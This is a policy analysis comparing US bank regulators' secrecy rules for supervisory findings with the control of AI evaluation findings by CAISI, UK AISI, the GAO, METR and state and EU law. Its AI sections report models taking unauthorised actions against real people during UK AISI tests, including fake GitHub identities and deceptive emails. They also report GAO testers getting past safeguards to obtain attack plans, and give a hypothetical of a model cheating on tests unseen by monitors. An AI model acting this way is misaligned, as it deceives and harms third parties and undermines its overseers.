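Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, criticised the whole system in a speech to California bankers in January. ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026) reported her saying that banks could be liable for sharing fraud-related CSI with each other, even when doing so would help them resist new kinds of fraud. She said the fear of criminal penalties also limited cooperation on cyber security, and that CSI could shield abusive supervision, presumably because a bank that thinks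 its examiner has treated it unfairly cannot say so in public.

In the speech *Modernizing Supervision And Regulation*, Bowman also noted that the Federal Reserve first published its operating principles for supervisors in October 2025. The principles show outsiders how examiners are supposed to behave, but not how they treat any particular bank.

The OCC (2026) listed more problems with its own rule. It found that the broad definition and the mention of criminal penalties had made banks reluctant to decide what the rule covered, or even to ask for permission. Bankers had also told the agencies that secrecy made it harder to fix the problems examiners found and hurt community banks' partnerships with other companies. The OCC also knew that merging banks had a reason to get around the rule, because buyers strongly needed the findings. Jiampietro's testimony in the Goldman case that client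 banks had given him "all sorts of" CSI suggests that this temptation was real.

The direct cost of asking for permission is small. The FDIC received about 2,900 disclosure requests in ten years and estimated that its proposal would have made about 655 of them unnecessary. That would save banks at least $19,807 a year, or about $290 per request. Many of the other requests probably come from outside the banking industry. In a random sample of 50, the FDIC found 17 from government bodies and only 19 that it could identify as from banks. The better argument for reform is that having to ask leads banks to delay decisions and to leave some requests unmade, but the FDIC had no data to measure either effect.

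### Which documents the proposals would cover

The OCC would divide its non-public information into two categories. The first, CSI, would be anything the OCC may withhold under FOIA Exemption 8, or under Exemption 5 because of the bank examination privilege. The second would be everything else, including confidential information about the OCC's own finances that it has given to another agency. Recipients could disclose information in the second category unless the OCC had attached conditions to it. The FDIC would keep a single broad category of "confidential information", which covers any FDIC record that is exempt from FOIA and anything "derived from or related to" such a record.

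Like the Federal Reserve, both agencies would exclude documents that a bank creates for its own business purposes and keeps in its own possession.

Documents that a bank writes after receiving a finding are harder to classify. The OCC exclusion does not cover documents that a bank prepared "for" one of four federal agencies in response to supervision, or anything that contains or summarises an agency's feedback. Suppose examiners criticise a bank's slow software updates, and its technology department writes a repair plan that never mentions the examiners. On a literal reading, the plan is not CSI because the department wrote it for the bank's managers. But the OCC also says it wants to cover information created "in connection with" supervision, which could include the plan. The Federal Reserve declined to settle the same question in 2020.

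The FDIC's draft repeats the conflict in the Federal Reserve's 1997 rule, so it is unclear whether directors' minutes that quote an MRA are confidential. In *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), the law firm Simpson Thacher doubts that either exclusion does much to clarify the status of internal documents that discuss regulatory problems.

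### Who could see a finding without permission

The two agencies chose similar groups of recipients but set different conditions. In most cases recipients would have to sign a "qualifying confidentiality agreement" with the bank under American law that limits what they can do with the information.

| | FDIC proposal | OCC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General test for sharing | Necessary or appropriate for business purposes | Necessary or appropriate for the efficacy of supervision |
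| Affiliates | No agreement needed | No agreement needed |
| Outside lawyers and auditors | Agreement | Same terms as other service providers |
| Other service providers | Agreement | Agreement, written contract, business need, American incorporation, and an entry in the bank's log |
| Candidates for senior executive jobs | Agreement, after a job offer | Agreement and approval by the bank's board, once interviews have begun; one candidate at a time for each job |
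| Majority shareholder | Agreement | Approval still required, but the OCC is considering an exception |
| Possible merger partners | Agreement; three in five years, with no limit after the parties sign a merger deal | Agreement; three for each transaction |
| Non-profit bodies, including trade associations | Approval still required, but the FDIC asks whether to change this | Agreement, for publishing anonymous totals or for a trade association's advocacy |
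| Recipients chosen by the parent holding company | Same recipients and conditions as for the bank | Approval still required, but the OCC is considering an exception |

Each agreement would have to name the agency as a third-party beneficiary, so the agency could sue to enforce the contract without having signed it. The agency could then rely on a written promise, whereas now it may have to argue about who owns the information when a consultant misuses its findings. For a careless consultant, a lawsuit seems like a more useful threat than prison, though the contract would not bind anyone to whom he leaked the finding.

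The OCC would ask much more of service providers than the FDIC would. Providers would have to accept OCC regulation and enforcement as if the bank were doing the work itself, and acknowledge that they are "institution-affiliated parties", a legal status under federal banking law. Simpson Thacher expects this to be controversial and to make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors. The firm has an interest, since it is one of the service providers that would have to sign. But its objection is strong, because national banks can already show findings to their lawyers and auditors without these terms, so a proposal meant to loosen the rule would tighten it for those two groups. The OCC has asked whether the requirement is too burdensome, and it probably is.

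The OCC would also make it easier for a national bank to share CSI with other federal agencies, though the bank would have to send the OCC a copy first:

- **The Federal Reserve.** The bank could share what the Federal Reserve needs for its statutory duties, unless the OCC objected within 15 days.
- **The FDIC.** The same 15 days would apply, but the FDIC would have to demand the information and need it for deposit insurance assessments, backup supervision or dealing with failed banks.
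- **Other federal agencies.** The agency would have to demand the information and promise the bank in writing not to disclose it, in an agreement that the OCC could enforce in court. The OCC would have 30 days to object.

An agency that wants evidence for a case against a bank may dislike having to sign a contract with that bank. State agencies would not benefit, although the OCC asks whether they should.

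Neither proposal would solve the problem Bowman began with, because banks still could not exchange fraud-related findings unless they were affiliates or merger partners. The OCC is considering an exception for sharing between banks, but worries that banks would press each other to disclose findings, which might make them less open with examiners.

### Showing a finding to a buyer

Merger partners, whom the Federal Reserve left out of its 2020 changes, would benefit most. The OCC now argues that sharing findings with buyers helps supervision, because a buyer that has read the examiners' criticisms can judge whether it has the money and skill to deal with them, and can start planning before the deal closes.

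Suppose a national bank with an MRA about its slow software updates is negotiating a sale. Under the OCC's proposal, it could give the MRA to a serious buyer that had signed a confidentiality agreement. The buyer would also have to send the OCC a written acknowledgment that examiners did not write the MRA to help buyers and that the buyer will do its own research, along with a waiver of any claim against the OCC if the finding turned out to be wrong.

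The buyer could then offer a lower price but could not refer to the MRA in the merger contract. The OCC is worried about contracts that make a sale depend on a change in the bank's ratings or examination report. If a billion-dollar sale depended on the OCC lifting an MRA, both companies would have a strong reason to press the examiners to lift it. The buyer could presumably still make the sale depend on the software itself, for example by requiring the bank to install urgent updates within a week.

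The FDIC would also require a waiver of claims, but its limit of three buyers would not reset with each new transaction, as the OCC's would. If a bank showed its findings to three possible buyers in 2027 and failed to agree a sale, it would need permission to show them to a fourth in 2029, unless it had already signed a merger agreement with that buyer. In that case, the buyer would have had to set a price without reading the findings. Simpson Thacher puts the OCC's limit at two, but the OCC's explanation refers to "no more than three".

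The FDIC would let a possible merger partner receive findings only if it is an insured bank, and would let that bank's affiliates, auditors and lawyers receive them too. The OCC would also include the buyer's consultants, provided that both the consultants and the buyer's lawyers are based in the United States. Both agencies are trying to limit how widely the findings are shared, but a large merger can involve dozens of people who need to read them.

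### Could a bank publish its own findings?

The OCC explains that under its proposal a bank could show its examination report to an affiliate, "but not generally", and nearly every other recipient would have to promise secrecy. The OCC's summary for bankers, *Bank Supervision* (2026), likewise describes disclosure "in limited circumstances". OBA's *OCC offers new requirements for releasing confidential data* (2026) says the OCC would let regulated companies "publicly share" CSI, which is wrong about current findings.

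A few parts of the proposal would bring information to the public indirectly. People could publish statistics and anonymous anecdotes that did not reveal anyone's affairs, even indirectly. This would help a university that had collected findings from 40 banks more than it would help a single bank, because readers would assume that a bank publishing an "anonymous" story about an unreasonable examiner was talking about itself.

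A bank could also give its findings to a non-profit body that combined them with other banks' findings and published the totals. A trade association could also use them to lobby for its members. According to Simpson Thacher, the agreement would have to describe a specific data collection lasting no more than three months. The totals might let outsiders study how examiners treat banks. But each bank would choose whether to take part, and a bank with a grievance would have more reason to do so than one whose examiner was too lenient. An association could show that examiners had issued 200 trivial MRAs, but outsiders would have no way to count the serious problems those examiners had missed. A random sample released by the OCC would be much better evidence.

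The OCC's questions to the public go further than its proposal. It asks whether it should itself publish MRAs or ratings after a certain time, possibly without the banks' names. It also acknowledges an "inherent tension" between its secrecy rules and securities law, and asks what banks should be able to disclose in their regular SEC filings for investors. SVB's holding company would have faced this problem if it had wanted to explain the restrictions on its expansion. An answer to either question could help depositors and investors more than all six of the OCC's proposed exceptions.

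### Records more than 25 years old

Both agencies would relax secrecy after 25 years, sooner than the 35 years Tahyar suggested to Congress. The OCC reasons that by then most of the people involved will have left and most of the criticisms will no longer apply, so disclosure is unlikely to discourage anyone from being frank today. This argument is convincing, and it would probably support a shorter limit too, since few examiners are likely to soften a report because somebody might read it in 15 years.

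The FDIC and OCC proposals differ on who could release old records. Under the FDIC proposal, a bank could disclose a finding 25 years after its creation unless the FDIC told it not to, as long as the bank respected privacy and trade secrets. Under the OCC proposal, anyone could request the record under FOIA, and the OCC would release it unless an exemption applied and the agency had good cause to refuse.

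The OCC's version would be much more useful to historians because they could ask the OCC for its reports on a failed national bank, such as the ones on Franklin National that Judge Weinstein released only under a protective order. Banks have little reason to publish embarrassing reports about themselves, and failed ones no longer can. The OCC would still have a lot of discretion, because it could find good cause to refuse whenever disclosure conflicted with "the purposes of the subpart", which include confidentiality.

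A 25-year wait is also too long for anyone who wants to know why a bank just failed. Under the OCC proposal, CSI remains CSI after a bank closes, so an examination report on a national bank that failed in 2026 could stay secret until 2051. An inspector general's report might reveal the main findings much earlier, as one did for SVB, but only if the losses were large enough.

### Ownership and the threat of prosecution

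The OCC would delete its rule's reference to the theft statute. It argued that the reference discourages lawful sharing, that the Justice Department, not the OCC, decides whom to prosecute, and that recent court decisions have made it less clear when misusing this information is a crime. It also cited the administration's policy against attaching criminal penalties to too many regulatory offences. The OCC does not expect to refer anyone for prosecution "absent extraordinary circumstances", but it could still do so.

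The OCC would also claim to own less. Its current rule treats all non-public OCC information as its property. Under the proposal, the OCC would claim information only while it holds it, or to the extent that the rule restricts further disclosure. This would make little difference to a banker who emails an examination report to a friend. The rule would still forbid that disclosure, so the OCC would still have a property right in the report, and a prosecutor could still argue that the banker had given away government property. The FDIC, by contrast, would continue to own its confidential information no matter who holds it.

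The OCC would accept much of what judges have already decided about court orders. A bank could disclose CSI if a federal court ordered it to, as long as the OCC had had the opportunity to oppose the order, whether or not it did so. A bank in Bankers Trust's position would no longer have to choose between contempt of court and breaking its regulator's rule. The exception does not mention orders from state courts.

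The OCC also argues that sharing CSI would not waive the bank examination privilege, because everyone on its list of recipients has a common interest in effective supervision. This is plausible for an affiliate or a consultant who is helping to fix a problem. A possible buyer less clearly shares that interest, since it can use the finding to bargain down the price and then walk away. If rival banks have already seen a supervisory opinion, a plaintiff might reasonably argue in court that she should be allowed to read it too.

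### Whether the ban restrains speech

Bowman said in January that the definition of CSI was so vague and broad that it would "effectively prohibit constructive speech and information sharing", according to ABA Banking Journal. In the reported remarks, she did not claim that the policy breaches the First Amendment, which protects free speech, but there is a constitutional argument against it. American courts are usually suspicious of rules that make people get an official's permission before they speak. Here the official works for the agency that the speaker may want to criticise. For example, a bank that thinks its examiner is incompetent, or has pressed it to drop a lawful customer, needs the regulator's consent to publish the evidence.

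The best reply is that the bank can still discuss its own business and criticise regulation in general, but may not repeat an opinion it received in confidence. Judges impose similar limits when they let a litigant read documents under a protective order. A public rating could also hurt people who had no part in the dispute, such as the bank's other creditors. The comparison with a protective order is imperfect, though, because a litigant asks for the documents and accepts the conditions, whereas a bank cannot choose whether to be examined.

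The OCC's proposal would ease the first problem slightly, since a trade association could use its members' findings to complain on their behalf, but it would create a more serious problem for the press. It would forbid any "person" who obtains unauthorised access to the OCC's non-public information to disclose or copy it further. On a literal reading, this would cover a news organisation that received recordings from inside the OCC similar to Carmen Segarra's. The First Amendment strongly protects the press when it publishes true information about the government, so a court might well refuse to enforce the clause against a journalist who had obtained the recordings legally.

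### How far sharing should go

The case for looser rules is strongest for sharing findings with affiliates, lawyers and the firms that help a bank fix its problems. They need the findings to do their work, and the FDIC has been approving requests to share with them for years. It has not observed that sharing with affiliates puts its information at risk. If a bank has to wait for permission that it will almost certainly get, it takes longer to make the repairs that the examiners asked for.

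Supporters of strict secrecy can object that more people would see the findings. Goldman employees used documents they knew were confidential to win business, and every consultant who receives a finding will have other clients. The law firm Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* warns that the proposal would "counterintuitively" demand more vigilance, presumably because banks would have to make decisions that the OCC makes now. The OCC has also noticed a problem of bargaining power. If a small bank depends on one technology company for its payments, the company could demand to see the bank's findings before renewing the contract. At present the bank can refuse on the ground that the law forbids sharing them.

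Wider sharing could also affect what examiners write. The OCC recognizes a concern that examiners might feel pressure to adjust their findings to suit a merger, and it relies on the buyer's written acknowledgement to prevent this. The acknowledgement may protect the OCC from a disappointed buyer, but an examiner could still worry that harsh wording might prevent a bank's sale. The ban on mentioning findings in merger contracts probably does more to reduce that pressure.

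Sharing ratings with possible buyers could also be unfair to other investors. A buyer could learn of a poor rating, while minority shareholders who might vote on the sale could not. Confidentiality agreements prevent the buyer from disclosing the rating, but they don't help the shareholders decide whether the price is fair.

### Where the rules stand

The current rules remain in force until the agencies issue final ones. Comments on both proposals closed on 5 October. The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) moved the agency's deadline from 31 August to match the OCC's. The American Bankers Association had asked for more time, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC pushes back comment deadline for disclosure rule* (2026).

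Banks' representatives broadly support the changes. ICBA (2026), which represents community banks, said it had advocated for what the FDIC proposed. ABA Banking Journal reported on 6 October that the American Bankers Association had urged the regulators to coordinate so that banks do not face different disclosure requirements. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks the proposals would bring the three agencies' rules closer together but leave material differences.

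The Federal Reserve has been slower. Bowman said in January that it was reviewing its rules and might exempt some limited uses from the definition of CSI. In August, Simpson Thacher still described a Federal Reserve proposal as only a possibility.

The differences matter because several regulators often have findings on the same bank. The OCC and the FDIC both warn that their permission would not override another agency's restrictions. So even under the FDIC's new rule, a bank examined jointly by the FDIC and a state might have to ask the state before showing the report to its own auditor.

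## Who controls AI evaluation findings now

An AI evaluation finding is a tester's conclusion about a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, together with the supporting evidence. AI developers usually can't look up who owns a finding and who may read it, whereas American banks can do so for an examiner's finding. Control depends on who ran the test, how they got access to the model, and what they promised in return. Many of those promises are in private agreements, and the US government is keeping its newest set of terms secret.

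### CAISI and its agreements with developers

The US government's main AI tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most documents about its work use the name CAISI.

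By the spring of 2026 five developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. OpenAI and Anthropic had had agreements since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them later. The companies can withdraw at any time. No statute requires them to submit a model, and CAISI cannot block a release. The Next Web also describes the agreements as "not contracts", which may go too far, because a company can be free to stop sending models while CAISI remains bound to confidentiality about those it has already received. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, also forbids federal employees to disclose confidential business information from their work unless the law authorises it.

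Suppose a developer sends CAISI an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, as developers often do, and CAISI finds that the model can plan an attack on a hospital's network. The Trade Secrets Act clearly protects what the developer told CAISI about the model. CAISI's own finding is more like an examiner's opinion of a bank, but CAISI has no rule like the Federal Reserve's Part 261 to stop the developer from repeating it, and Congress has not given CAISI the power to issue one. The developer can therefore announce the result unless its agreement with CAISI forbids it.

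In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published descriptions of weaknesses in their safeguards that CAISI and its British counterpart had found. A bank that published an MRA in the same way would break the law. However, both companies had already worked to fix the weaknesses they described, which is when a company is most willing to discuss them.

CAISI has published little about the models it tests under these agreements. The Next Web counted more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models the public has never seen. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites two published evaluations, both of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI could test them without making any promises to the company. But the agreements evidently did not rule out all publication, since in late 2024 the American and British institutes published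 joint results from pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Later that month, Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross asking him to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" because its reports helped other researchers and warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

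CAISI had still not resumed publication in November, according to the Associated Press (AP) article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think the arrangement might bring CAISI more prominence and money. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and no permanent leader. Nobody has shown that a finding was altered, but the pause means the White House, not the developer, can now in effect veto what CAISI publishes.

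A private partner can sometimes publish findings when CAISI doesn't. Scale AI, which makes tests and data for AI developers, recently released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISI under a research agreement. Scale tested about 30 models on the questions and made the results public, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models often answered questions they had themselves flagged as potentially dangerous.

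### The order of June 2026

The pause came a week after President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that set up a second system of testing under different officials. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

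The agencies are to share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it is unclear who decides what is appropriate. The next sentence of the order gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. That phrase probably means the decision to designate a model, but Budd read it as also covering the decision to share. A bank receives its examiner's report, but under either reading a developer cannot insist on seeing the assessment of its own model, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

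The order also directed officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure. Those requirements clearly protect the developer's secrets from careless officials, but the wording leaves unclear whether the developer may publish the officials' conclusions, or whether the officials may publish them over the developer's objection. The framework might answer these questions, but the government has not released it.

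### The unpublished framework

Officials presented the finished framework to a group of companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that only participating companies would learn the details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies had marked up a draft but could not scan or photograph the final version at the August meeting. A company that later disagrees with the government about who may disclose a finding may therefore have no copy of the framework to consult.

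Press reports give some of the framework's terms. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, but her source said it defined neither condition clearly. Models that anyone can download seem to be outside the framework. Several officials, rather than a single agency, carry out the review. They hold the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Axios found that the final version had no process for companies to report incidents to the public.

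The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*), so its reasons have to be inferred. The Journal's sources connected the pause at CAISI with a fear that people could misuse advanced models for cyber attacks or biological weapons. The order classifies the benchmarking. For at least some material, the risk of misuse is a stronger reason for secrecy than most of those that bank regulators give. A test that shows how to make a model attack a power grid is dangerous to publish, whether or not it would embarrass the developer.

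The case for classifying some details of AI evaluations is much weaker when applied to the rules. Londoño (2026) accepts that some details should be classified but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, he argues that if outsiders cannot check the method, the government's approval will not persuade anyone that a model is safe, and a refusal will look political. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, published by Tech Policy Press, makes the related complaint that decisions inside an intelligence agency are hard to contest.

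People with opposing views on AI regulation have objected to the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime", although the order expressly states that it does not create one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, objected that only technology companies knew what was in the rulebook. More than two dozen groups from the left and the right later asked for the rulebook to be published, according to a letter obtained by Semafor.

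Bank regulators have kept some of their instructions secret too, but the CAMELS criteria are public, so a bank that gets a 3 for management can compare the grade with a published standard. A developer that was not in the August meeting cannot make that comparison for a covered model. One argument for keeping the exact test questions secret is that developers could train a model to pass them, much as banks could exploit a published stress test model. That argument doesn't justify secrecy about which agency conducts the review or who may see the results.

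Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked four agencies for the framework under FOIA on 7 August and sued on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The first 132 pages arrived within two weeks with almost everything redacted. The two sides then agreed on a shorter list of documents, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

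The White House withheld 30 records totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cited Exemption 1 (properly classified information), Exemption 3 (information that another statute protects), and Exemption 5 (privileged communications within and between agencies).

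Exemption 5 looks like the weakest of these. The framework is a finished policy rather than advice about one, and officials had shown it to companies with a large interest in its contents. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to apply the exemption to communications with outsiders who were pursuing their own interests. Exemption 1 will be harder to defeat, because judges usually defer to the government on what is classified, and showing classified material to people with security clearances doesn't declassify it. Even so, at least part of the seven-page document, such as the definitions, is probably safe to release.

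### Whether FOIA reaches a CAISI finding

The Protect Democracy case concerns the rules for testing, so its outcome won't determine whether someone can obtain the results of a test. FOIA applies to CAISI because CAISI is part of a federal department. CAISI could not use Exemption 8 to withhold results, since it does not supervise financial institutions. It would have to rely on the exemptions that other agencies use, most obviously Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person".

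The Supreme Court made Exemption 4 easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer's description of its unreleased model would probably qualify. It is less certain that a conclusion CAISI reached by running its own tests would qualify, because CAISI did not obtain it from anyone.

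In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors* (2010), reporters wanted details of the Federal Reserve's emergency loans to banks, and the Federal Reserve claimed Exemption 4. The Second Circuit rejected the claim because the Federal Reserve had created the information by deciding to lend and had not obtained it from the borrowers. A CAISI finding is also, in part, information the government created. The government could still withhold any part that would reveal what the developer had supplied, such as how a safeguard works.

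Another possible obstacle is a federal law on cooperative research and development agreements between government laboratories and companies. It lets a laboratory withhold some results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential business information had they come from the company. The Federal Reserve lacked this protection for information it had produced itself. If CAISI tests a model under such an agreement, it can treat its own finding almost as though the developer had written it.

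| What someone asks for | Exemption the government would probably cite | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's account of its safeguards | 4 | Whether the developer really kept it private |
| CAISI's final report on a model now on sale | 4, or 3 if a research agreement applies | Whether CAISI obtained the conclusion or created it |
| CAISI's draft of that report | 5 | Whether CAISI can separate the facts from the advice |
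| An NSA score from the classified process | 1 and 3 | Whether the score is properly classified |

For most of these exemptions, CAISI would also have to show that it reasonably foresees harm from disclosure, as the government had to in *Leopold*. CAISI could argue that a developer might stop submitting models if it published a damaging report. This cooperation argument is more convincing here than in banking because developers, unlike banks, can legally refuse to take part. The argument would not justify withholding a report on DeepSeek, which never agreed to cooperate.

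### What UK AISI and the GAO publish

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government's technology department, also depends on developers for early access, but it now names the models in its published results. In its first results, published in 2024, it identified four models only by colours. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 the institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions that two models had taken against real people and organisations during its cyber security tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models had created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails.

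This was also embarrassing for the institute, because it had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off important safeguards, and its researchers did not fully understand why the models had moved on to real targets. The institute published anyway, but GitHub had already seen some of the activity, so it might have become public regardless.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) restricts who can see its tests and findings. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from its first year of testing, describes how it gives each developer and each pre-release test a code name and separates staff into groups that see only what they need. AISI aims to report to the developer before release without revealing its full methods, because a developer that knew the questions could prepare for them. It also asks developers not to log its tests. At that stage, it was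 still working out how to tell developers about findings with national security implications, so a developer may not receive everything AISI learns about its model.

The post sets out no rule on whether a developer can delay or veto a public report, and no statute does either. Section 348, the British secrecy rule for financial regulators, does not apply to the institute. If someone requested a finding under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, officials could cite exemptions for information given in confidence, commercial interests and national security. For the last two, they must generally weigh the public interest in disclosure.

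Testers have more freedom when they don't ask for permission. In the spring of 2026, the GAO tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and got past each product's safeguards in less than 12 hours. Two of the products helped plan a bombing and two helped plan an attack on the electrical grid. Experts judged the plans largely viable.

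The GAO finished its report on 16 October and released it a month later. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the report left out the prompts, the methods for defeating the safeguards, and which product had produced which plan. The GAO printed the companies' replies and agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the products. It therefore warned the public about a danger without giving instructions for causing it. But the GAO could test only products on sale, so the warning came after their release. It also could not examine models without safeguards, which CAISI and UK AISI do.

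### Outside evaluators

For evaluators outside government, control over findings depends mostly on the contract. METR, a California non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, described some of its terms with OpenAI in its August 2025 report on GPT-5. METR had seen sensitive information about the model under a nondisclosure agreement. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before METR could publish it. METR said that none of the other reports on its website had needed such approval.

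A right to approve a report is much stronger than a right to check a draft for trade secrets. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model cheated in a third of its tests, and that the developer's monitoring software missed half of these cases. A developer that may only remove secrets could cut a sentence about how the software works. One that must approve the text could object to the numbers or block the report entirely. An evaluator with a good reputation can threaten to stop working with the developer, which probably restrains it. But readers see only the published reports and cannot tell whether any others were written.

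METR's disclosure helps readers judge the report, and other evaluators could easily copy it. The developer's influence also begins earlier, when it chooses whom to invite. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. The GAO's covert tests and CAISI's work on DeepSeek are exceptions, but the claim is close to true for models that are not yet on sale.

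Two companies have promised to give outside evaluators more access. In a September 2026 essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators would be somewhat like the examiners whom the New York Fed stationed inside Goldman Sachs, and could notice things that no developer would think to test for.

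The comparison with banking fails on who controls the findings. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can publish a report on its own authority. An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company at its invitation, and her agreement with the company determines what she may publish, when, and whether the company sees it first. Outsiders should not assume that her access lets her report a finding over the company's objection unless the agreement says so.

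### Developers' own reports and the state laws

Most of what the public knows about a new model's risks comes from its developer. Developers usually release a model with a "system card" that describes the tests they ran and often summarises what outside testers found. The developer owns its results and decides what to include. For years disclosure was voluntary, and the only penalty for leaving out a bad result was criticism.

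California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made part of this practice mandatory. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Before or when such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger public safety, cybersecurity or national security. If it does, it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as possible, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

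The law does not require an independent audit or give outside evaluators a right to publish. A developer that hires outside evaluators must describe their involvement but need not attach their reports.

California also receives some findings in confidence. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and must report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These filings are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office is to publish an anonymized annual summary of incidents. This is a little like bank supervision, in which officials receive confidential reports and publish totals. The important difference is that bank examiners make their own findings, while California receives the developer's. The law also doesn't make the filings state property, so developers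 can publish their copies.

SB 53 also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Like the securities rule in *Macquarie*, this could encourage bland wording. But the developer must publish something about each new model, so it can't stay silent. The law also protects employees who work on safety if they report a serious danger to the authorities, even if a contract forbids them from doing so.

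New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar publication duties on AI developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. It puts its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that penalised Goldman over leaked bank findings. The office's staff will therefore have colleagues with long experience of handling confidential reports, although the banking rules will not apply to AI developers.

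### The European duty of confidentiality

The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a general law on these findings. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand a developer's documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the Commission does not need the developer's agreement to evaluate a model. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents.

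Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain in their work. In doing so, they must protect interests that include trade secrets, the effectiveness of inspections and audits, and national security. Experts who test a model for the Commission are also bound by these rules.

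Article 78 ties secrecy to the protection of particular interests, whereas Article 53 gives bank supervisors a closed list of exceptions. Article 78 also leaves the authorities free to issue warnings. If the Commission found that a model could help a beginner make a nerve agent, it could presumably announce that the model was dangerous while keeping the method secret. Someone who wanted the full evaluation could apply for it under the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

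The developer remains free to publish, as ABN AMRO was when the ECB raised its capital requirement. Most of the leading developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice under which they give the Commission a detailed report on each of their most capable models. The code calls for them to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce a serious risk, so the Commission may soon hold a large collection of findings that nobody outside the developers has read.

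### Control by tester

| Tester | Who holds the finding | Who may publish it | Who can prevent publication | What governs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | CAISI, and the developer if told | CAISI in principle; the developer unless its agreement forbids it | The White House, in practice since June 2026 | Voluntary agreements, the Trade Secrets Act, FOIA |
| NSA and other agencies under the June 2026 order | The agencies, which share it "as appropriate" | Unclear, because the framework is secret | The government, by classifying it | The order, the framework, classification rules |
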